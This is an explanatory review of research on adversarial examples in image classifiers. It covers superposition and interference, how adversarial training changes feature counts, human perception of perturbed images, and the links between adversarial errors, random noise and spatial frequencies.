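Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A common hypothesis is that a trained network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so there are at most two in a plane and 512 in a layer that produces 512 numbers.

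A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is superposition. The cost is interference, the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + sum over other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Most features are absent from any one photograph, so the sum usually stays small. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an attacker can make the sum large by slightly activating many overlapping features at once. The conditions for this are common. For example, Stevinson and colleagues note that the 18-layer network ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from only 512 numbers.

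Suppose a network has to choose among four classes but has only two internal dimensions, so it represents each class by a direction, listed in the table. It multiplies each direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results, which gives the point (0.50, 0.40). It then scores each class by taking the dot product of this point with the class's direction.

| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Score before | Change in evidence | Evidence after | Score after |
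|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.04 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | −0.50 | +0.04 | 0.14 | −0.42 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.48 |

After adding the perturbation 0.04 · (−1, 1, 1, −1), class 1 still has the most evidence, 0.56 against 0.54, so class 1 is still the correct answer. But the network now scores class 2 higher, 0.48 to 0.42.

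Half of the perturbation changes the evidence for classes 3 and 4, even though the prediction switches from class 1 to class 2. Adding evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 because their directions are opposite, and removing evidence for class 4 raises the score of class 2 for the same reason. If the attacker had changed only the evidence for classes 1 and 2, the scores would have been 0.46 and 0.44, and the network would still have predicted class 1. With four dimensions, the network could have given each class a direction at right angles to the rest. Each score would then equal the evidence for that class, and no perturbation could change the prediction without changing the correct answer.

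### Attacks on a task with known answers

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a problem of this kind. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. The network compresses the input into fewer hidden numbers than there are classes and computes the class scores from those. After any perturbation, the researchers can add up the groups again to check whether the correct answer has changed, instead of assuming that a small perturbation preserves it.

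For a linear network, they proved that the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising the score of class k relative to class j is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ ( w_k − w_j )

Here w_k and w_j are the directions from which the network reads the two classes, and the columns of Wₑ are the directions it assigns to the inputs. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In the four-class example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, matching the pattern of the perturbation in the table.

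The researchers then compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions averaged 0.00. Some of this agreement is expected, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. As a more independent check, the researchers used an attack that relies on random search instead of gradients. Its perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 with the formula in the 90-class network.

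Varying the overlap is a stronger test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget the researchers tried. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes doesn't fully explain this drop, since accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 31.0% with six classes in two. In another test, the researchers forced one class to keep a direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

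The same geometry could explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's arrangement of directions is a rotated copy of another's, all the dot products are the same, and so is the best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent of one another, the networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Training tends to place features that often occur together where they interfere least, so strong correlations in the data limit the arrangements a network is likely to learn.

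Perhaps Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations exploited the parts of an arrangement that differ between networks. The toy experiments are consistent with this idea but do not test it.

### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the geometry still matters for photographs, where the evidence does not come in labelled groups and many layers separate the pixels from the class scores. They used vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores and varied its width.

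They estimated the effect of each successful attack on the class scores in two ways. The first estimate uses the gradients at the image. The second uses only the last layer's weights. For an attack from class s to class t, it takes the dot product of each class direction with w_t − w_s. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of estimates, leaving out s and t because the attack forces agreement on those classes. In one attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as predicted from the class directions.

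The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions, and the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Width of the bottleneck (for 10 classes) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Overlap | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
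| 10 | 89.1% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

The correlation fell steadily as the bottleneck widened, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell less, from 0.61 to 0.34. Poor accuracy at narrow widths doesn't explain the trend, because a ResNet-50 with a bottleneck of two kept 94.5% accuracy and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened. But when ten class scores depend on only two numbers, they can't change independently. Changing the prediction from "truck" to "car" has to change the other eight scores as well, so the engineered bottleneck makes some of the correlation inevitable.

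The last column is harder to reconcile with interference as the main cause. Overlap between class directions fell to a fifth of its former size, but accuracy under PGD rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of accuracy on unaltered pictures, accuracy under PGD fell from about 20% to 15%. Giving every class its own dimension made almost no difference in the vision transformer, although it had stopped the attacks completely in the toy task. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, so Stevinson and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that adversarial vulnerability is not simply a symptom of a network with too little capacity. That seems right, but the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability arises before the last layer. It might come from interference between features in earlier layers, where no one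 has a list of the true features to check against.

Real classifiers seldom have such a bottleneck, so the researchers also trained vision transformers without one. They increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, instead. The last layer still received 384 numbers, but the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of their variation fell from 29 to 6. As it fell, the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap can therefore shape attacks even when a network has plenty of dimensions available. The correlation describes which scores an attack changes, though, not how easily the attack succeeds.

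Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The untrained networks in Daniely and Mehalel's theorem are fragile even though they have learned no features to superpose, which supports this caution.

### Adversarial training and the amount of superposition

If interference causes much of the vulnerability, networks that resist perturbations should have less superposition. Elhage and colleagues had tested this in networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it entirely required training with perturbations 80% as large as the input. They were reluctant to guess how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

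Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. They used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was absent from the data. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. When they added adversarially perturbed inputs to the training data, the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

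The number of features per dimension did not fully predict vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, like the four classes in the example above, and some adversarially trained networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' results. In these toy networks, a successful attack is one that increases the reconstruction error, which is not the same as causing a wrong label.

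Gorton and Lewis also examined real networks, using ResNet18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several perturbation budgets. Nobody can count the true features in such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each of the first network's internal states by combining a few of them. With the same number of dictionary entries, it rebuilt the states of the more resistant networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the internal states vary in fewer independent ways, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped less.

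They also counted how many dictionary entries were active for 100,000 pictures before and after perturbation. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 entries were active for unaltered pictures and 351 for pictures perturbed with PGD. The increases in earlier stages were much smaller, such as from 73 to 101 in the stage before. (In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences in an early version of their chart.) An attack that works by activating many overlapping features should produce this kind of increase. But the one-step sign method raised the last-stage count only to 128, although it too can change a network's predictions. A near-tripling of active entries may therefore be typical of strong attacks but not necessary for a wrong answer. The increase may also occur because describing an unfamiliar internal state takes more entries from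 a dictionary learned from ordinary pictures.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They too start from a sparse autoencoder, but calculate the number of "effective features" from each entry's share of the total activity, p:

F = exp( − sum over entries of p · log p )

F is 4 if four entries are equally active, but about 1.2 if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights.

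On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. On ten-class tasks in small networks, it lowered the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers increased up to fourfold. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. They conclude that a network becomes resistant by adding features if it has spare capacity and by removing them if it doesn't.

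This pattern might reconcile the two sets of results, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes require much more from a network of that size than CIFAR-10's ten. But no one has run both measures on the same networks, and both depend on how well the autoencoder works. Bereska and colleagues recommend their counts only for comparing networks measured in the same way. The count also doesn't record how features are arranged, so a network could hold more features but have the harmful overlaps where they are less useful to an attacker. Their results do rule out the simple prediction that a more resistant network always has less superposition.

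### From class directions to describable errors

In the toy task, each input is evidence for a named class, so one can explain every part of a perturbation. In the vision transformer, one can explain a perturbation only by the classes it affects. For example, pushing a truck towards "car" also moves "ship" and "horse". The predicted shifts depend only on the weights of the last layer, so they are the same for every photograph of a truck. They don't identify a failure mode, because they can't distinguish the trucks that the network will mistake for cars in ordinary use from those it will get right.

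The arrangement of class directions reflects similarities that people recognise. For example, networks trained from different random starting weights placed "cat" near "dog". Stevinson and colleagues think the arrangement probably resembles the confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier mistakes one class for another. Anyone with a labelled test set can compile that table without computing a perturbation. The resemblance also seems to disappear in better networks. When the researchers started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and its larger parent collection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that changed between training runs.

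Features in earlier layers might be easier to connect with visible cues, such as a petal or a patch of sky. Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They compared 10,000 pictures with their perturbed versions and measured how many dictionary entries were active and how much the sets of active entries overlapped, but did not identify what the entries represented. Gorton and Lewis also counted entries without describing them. Researchers could check whether the roughly 225 additional entries that PGD activates in the last stage of their ResNet18 share a theme. If Gorton and Lewis are right about the mechanism, there may be no common theme, because they expect the features to be unrelated except for their overlapping directions.

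## What people see in perturbations

Psychologists and machine learning researchers have studied what perturbations look like to people by showing them altered pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, showed them pictures that had led to such answers, and in most experiments asked them to guess the machine's label.

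### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In the first, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet, which classified them as familiar objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". For each pattern, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time; random guessing would have produced 50%.

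For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The share ranged from 81% to 98% across all eight experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and argued that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. Someone who guesses among 48 labels on 48 trials will match the network once on average, so two matches counted as above chance. About 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the patterns or more.

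The table gives the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated for each experiment.

| Pictures | Choice | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guessing the network's | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
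| Patterns like television static | Which of eight pictures fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The first five experiments did not use perturbations in the usual sense, because there was no original photograph to perturb. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement. One that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and one labelled "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles. When people had 48 labels to choose from, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns.

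The last three experiments started from a real digit, photograph or object, but the changes were visible. The attack on digits altered up to 14% of the pixels, often in important places. The corner patches sometimes looked like tiny versions of the target class, and people agreed with the classifier more often than chance for all 22. No experiment used a faint change spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher such a change, and suggested that human eyesight might be too limited to do so.

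In the first of their five experiments, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random labels with ones that fitted the same visible features. For example, AlexNet had labelled a bright orange curve "volcano", so participants chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. People could apparently use colour and shape to rule out unlikely answers, but not to identify the network's answer. When the researchers used the least convincing pattern for each label, agreement fell below chance, although the network was just as confident.

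They also made new static-like pictures by following the gradients of two ImageNet networks. Participants saw three at a time and picked the one that matched a label. Their agreement with the networks was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single picture. Even for patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people did slightly worse than chance when the alternative labels were plausible. Transfer between networks is therefore a poor predictor of whether a person will see anything in a pattern.

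### Faint perturbations and forced choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested perturbed versions of ordinary photographs on people. To make the perturbations as likely as possible to work on people, they computed each one against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. They also set the ℓ∞ size to 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual limit and large enough to notice on the screen. In each trial, a picture appeared for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random high-contrast patterns. The 38 participants then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

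As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its match with the photograph. The flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of photographs. People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later analysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and estimated the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

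A perturbation could cause errors simply by hiding useful parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which neither answer was right, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs, and used a slightly larger perturbation of 40. Participants chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of classes, so the perturbations did push them towards that class. Hiding may still explain some of the errors in the main experiment. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control.

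Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of sizes 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no time limit. In their most informative experiment, they showed 389 people two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less distorted version would score 50%, because the same pair appeared under both questions.

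Averaged over the four sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured 55% to 57% of the time. At size 2, they did so 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3% of the time. People would score 52% if they saw the intended difference on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, or if the perturbation swayed them very slightly on every trial. The effect seems real, since it appeared for every pair of classes and grew with the size of the perturbation. However, the perturbations were atypical in that the researchers computed them against six networks at once and made them survive rotation, shifting and rescaling, which may favour patterns that people can see.

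### Choosing a label and describing a change

A forced choice can reveal an influence that participants could not put into words, because they have to answer even if the two pictures look the same to them. A slight bias shows up only over thousands of answers. None of these experiments asked people to say what had changed. In a separate check, Veerabadran and colleagues' participants rarely misclassified single pictures, even with perturbations of size 16. Zhou and Firestone thought their own participants probably could not easily have named the target class without a list of labels. They compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud without mistaking the cloud for a dog.

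Some newer studies distinguish more carefully between recognising a class in an image and noticing that the image has been perturbed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a test for human viewers with ten class labels and a "Cannot tell" button, because otherwise a lucky guess would look the same as recognition. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether a picture had been perturbed, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Someone could do well in that survey by spotting grain in a clear sky, without knowing which class the grain favours.

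Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to describing what people respond to. They asked 396 people whether perturbations from convolutional networks or from vision transformers looked more like the target class. People preferred those from the transformers by 0.91 standard deviations. An edge-detection program found more edges in the transformer perturbations, often along contours in the original picture. People also tended to prefer whichever perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. These results give a rough description of what people respond to, faint lines along contours, but it came from a program and doesn't predict which photographs a network will get wrong.

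### Why adversarially trained models produce recognisable changes

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained models often look like features of the target class, such as fur or a beak. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two independent, normally distributed patterns distinguish cats from dogs. One is the shape of the ears, which measures +1 on average in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The other is a faint texture, which averages +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs. Its standard deviation is only 0.05, so it is the more reliable clue. The best linear rule weights each pattern by its average divided by its variance:

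- ears: 1 / 1² = 1
- texture: 0.1 / 0.05² = 40

The gradient here is just these two weights. An attacker who follows it alters the texture but barely changes the ears, and a person notices no difference.

Now suppose the rule must withstand any change of ℓ2 size up to 0.3. An attacker can move a cat's texture from +0.1 to −0.2, past the average for dogs, but can lower its ear measurement only from +1 to +0.7. The rule with the fewest errors under this attack has weights of about 0.72 for the ears and 0.25 for the texture. Its gradient lies mainly along the ear measurement, so a perturbation that follows it makes the ears look more like a dog's.

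Deep networks are not linear, and a pattern that withstands small changes is not necessarily one that people use. Experiments are needed to test whether the changes mean anything to people.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with perturbations from adversarially trained versions of it. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

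The most effective model had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. When its untargeted perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal, close to the 89% expected from random guessing. With targeted perturbations of the same size, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time. The ordinary network's untargeted perturbations had very little effect on people, and its targeted ones did not make them more likely to choose the target. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same limit did not make them more likely to choose it either.

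Unlike Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations, these did not depend on a very short exposure. The untargeted effect was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The source of the photographs didn't matter much either. Targeted perturbations succeeded 55% of the time on pictures collected from the internet and social media.

Gaziv and colleagues describe a size of 30 as small because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. In a 224 by 224 picture, however, a size of 30 typically changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale, roughly two and a half times what an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Perturbations within the usual range did have some effect. The probability that people chose the target passed 10% at a size of 9, or about 6 per pixel value, whereas people who still see the original animal seldom choose the target.

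*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks as models of the brain. The study used perturbations too faint for people to notice and scans of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Only the adversarially trained models had brain-like directions of response. The findings concern models fitted to brain data, and the effect of such perturbations on the brain itself remains unknown.

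People also differ in how they classify the same picture. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures on the border between two of a network's classes and used them to steer individual participants' choices. The pairs with the highest success rates were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Participants took longer over the pictures they disagreed about most. Fine-tuning the network on the group's answers made it about four percentage points more accurate at predicting them, and further tuning to each individual added about two. For pictures like these, there may be no single human answer for a perturbation to preserve.

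### Which model the change explains

A visual counterfactual is an image altered to show what would have to change for a classifier to label it differently. Targeted perturbations computed on adversarially trained models can serve as counterfactuals. Gaziv and colleagues, for instance, perturbed one photograph of a dog towards each of eight other animals. A person can say what changed in the resulting images, which is rarely possible with perturbations computed on an ordinary network.

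But the counterfactual explains only the model that produced it. In the linear example, the ordinary rule relied on the texture forty times as heavily as on the ears, while the adversarially trained rule relied on the ears almost three times as heavily as on the texture. A picture with altered ears would therefore explain the adversarially trained rule well but mislead readers about the ordinary one. Mądry's experiments suggest that adversarial training also changes real networks a great deal, since it made them less accurate on unaltered pictures.

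Gaziv and colleagues were studying human vision, not diagnosing ordinary classifiers. They tested each set of perturbations on people and on a second network trained in the same way as the first, so their results don't show how far an ordinary network uses the same features. A counterfactual could still suggest a possible failure to check. If a dog turned into a "bird" mainly by gaining a beak-like snout, a researcher could collect photographs of dogs with narrow snouts and measure how often the ordinary network classifies them as birds. Any evidence of a failure mode would come from those photographs rather than from the perturbation.

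### Perturbed pictures that people also misread

If perturbations on resistant models can change what people see, some of the errors counted in standard robustness tests may not be errors. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked this on CIFAR-10. Its adversarially trained network classified 73.71% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a record at the time, and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then labelled those 2,629 perturbed pictures and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

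The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four human raters gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the raters made the same mistake, because the picture now seemed to show another class. The other invalid pictures no longer showed anything clearly.

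CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and people misread some of them even without a perturbation. The three raters therefore labelled the originals too, and on average their accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed versions. They labelled the perturbed versions first, which kept them from remembering the answers. The sample leaned towards difficult pictures. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 even without an attack. Three raters from the research team are also too few, and too familiar with the project, to give a precise rate.

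Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the perturbed test pictures correctly. This assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which no one checked. The researchers' projections for larger networks and datasets flatten out close to the same figure. They suggest that invalid pictures explain this limit, but the match could be partly a coincidence.

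Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still misclassified 1,902 pictures that at least some raters could recognise. Invalid pictures are probably much less common in attacks on ordinary networks, since Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from such a network barely affect people.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes a similar observation about a different defence, which combines predictions from several resolutions of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed the class that people saw, though the paper gives no measured rate. Together with Bartoldson and colleagues' count, this informal observation suggests that a fixed budget becomes a less reliable test as models improve, because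 more of the successful attacks change the picture's apparent class.

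## Controlled changes that people can see: noise, texture, background and pose

Adversarial perturbations come from a search, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. Researchers can also start with a known property, such as graininess or background, change only that property, and measure how much the error rate rises. If accuracy falls when only the background differs, the change in background caused the extra errors. Random noise is the simplest property to test, and it has a close mathematical link with adversarial perturbations.

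### Random noise and the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that anyone who knows how often a classifier errs in random noise should expect adversarial errors close by. Their argument starts with a flat boundary, with the correct label on one side and a wrong label on the other. Suppose a picture lies at an ℓ2 distance d from this boundary, and Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number, also with standard deviation σ, and the prediction changes when it exceeds d. If μ is the error rate in noise, then

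d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does. For n pixel values, that length is typically σ√n, or about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. In the larger picture, the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly, would alter each value by about 0.15 on the 0–255 scale, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 and is easy to see.

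A nearby error therefore need not be a separate defect from the errors in visible noise. In this example, the same boundary produces both the 1% error rate in noise and the error at a distance of 0.23. To move the nearest error out to 0.5, the error rate on noisy copies would have to fall from 1% to about three in ten million.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. It can also be inaccurate for individual pictures. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle"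 error would be 0.246 away and a targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an "indri" error only 0.024 away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise report that the boundary near a picture can look flat or highly curved, depending on the directions in which it is sliced.

Part of the argument holds for boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as the theorem allows. However, the theorem applies to pictures that are already noisy, not directly to the clean original.

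The link also makes accuracy in noise a simple check on defences. Ford's group tested several published defences that had stopped gradient-based attacks from finding errors without removing the errors, and none improved accuracy in noise. But resistance to one kind of change does not guarantee resistance to the other. Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations, yet its accuracy in noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which breaks the assumption that the boundary is roughly flat.

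The geometry also doesn't describe how different adversarial and ordinary errors look to a person. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With training that approximated unlimited data, ordinary test errors lay mostly near that boundary, where people also find the pictures harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only perturbed pictures that the task could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, which fits the link between adversarial errors and noise. But even if both kinds of error come from the same boundary, studying the adversarial ones may reveal little about which ordinary pictures are difficult.

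People can describe a photograph as grainy, and cameras produce grain in poor light, so in that respect the noise result is more useful than one from an adversarial perturbation. It doesn't reveal which features of the picture the network was using, so researchers have varied the kind of noise to find out.

### Spatial frequencies and common corruptions

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. Low spatial frequencies are broad waves that carry large patches of colour and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures, always with the same ℓ2 size, and recorded the error rate for each frequency.

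An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise made networks much more resistant to high frequencies but slightly less resistant to the lowest ones. On images with added noise of only very low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

High frequencies can predict the class well. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures that kept only the highest frequencies. The remaining patterns were almost invisible until the researchers amplified them, yet a network classified more than 50% of the pictures correctly. With only low frequencies, a network scored above 30% on pictures that looked like simple blobs of colour. The first result partly describes some non-robust features as fine detail, but fine detail includes everything from fur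 to the grain of a wall, so this description does not identify a failure mode.

The researchers used CIFAR-10-C to test whether the shift in frequencies matters for more familiar kinds of damage. It is a companion to ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. AutoAugment is a training method that applies a varied mixture of image changes. For this test, the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains both.

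| Training | Unaltered pictures | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Adversarial training made networks better at handling noise and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but worse at handling fog and contrast changes, which mainly affect low ones. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies. But when Yin's group trained a network on random noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The explanation is therefore incomplete, and fog must have some relevant property that its average frequencies do not capture.

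The perturbations show the same shift. PGD perturbations computed on the ordinary network contained far more high-frequency detail than natural pictures do, while those computed on the adversarially trained network had a mix much like that of natural pictures. This may help explain why people can recognise something in the second kind. Filtering out fine detail would not necessarily protect an ordinary network, because it also errs when someone adds lower-frequency waves.

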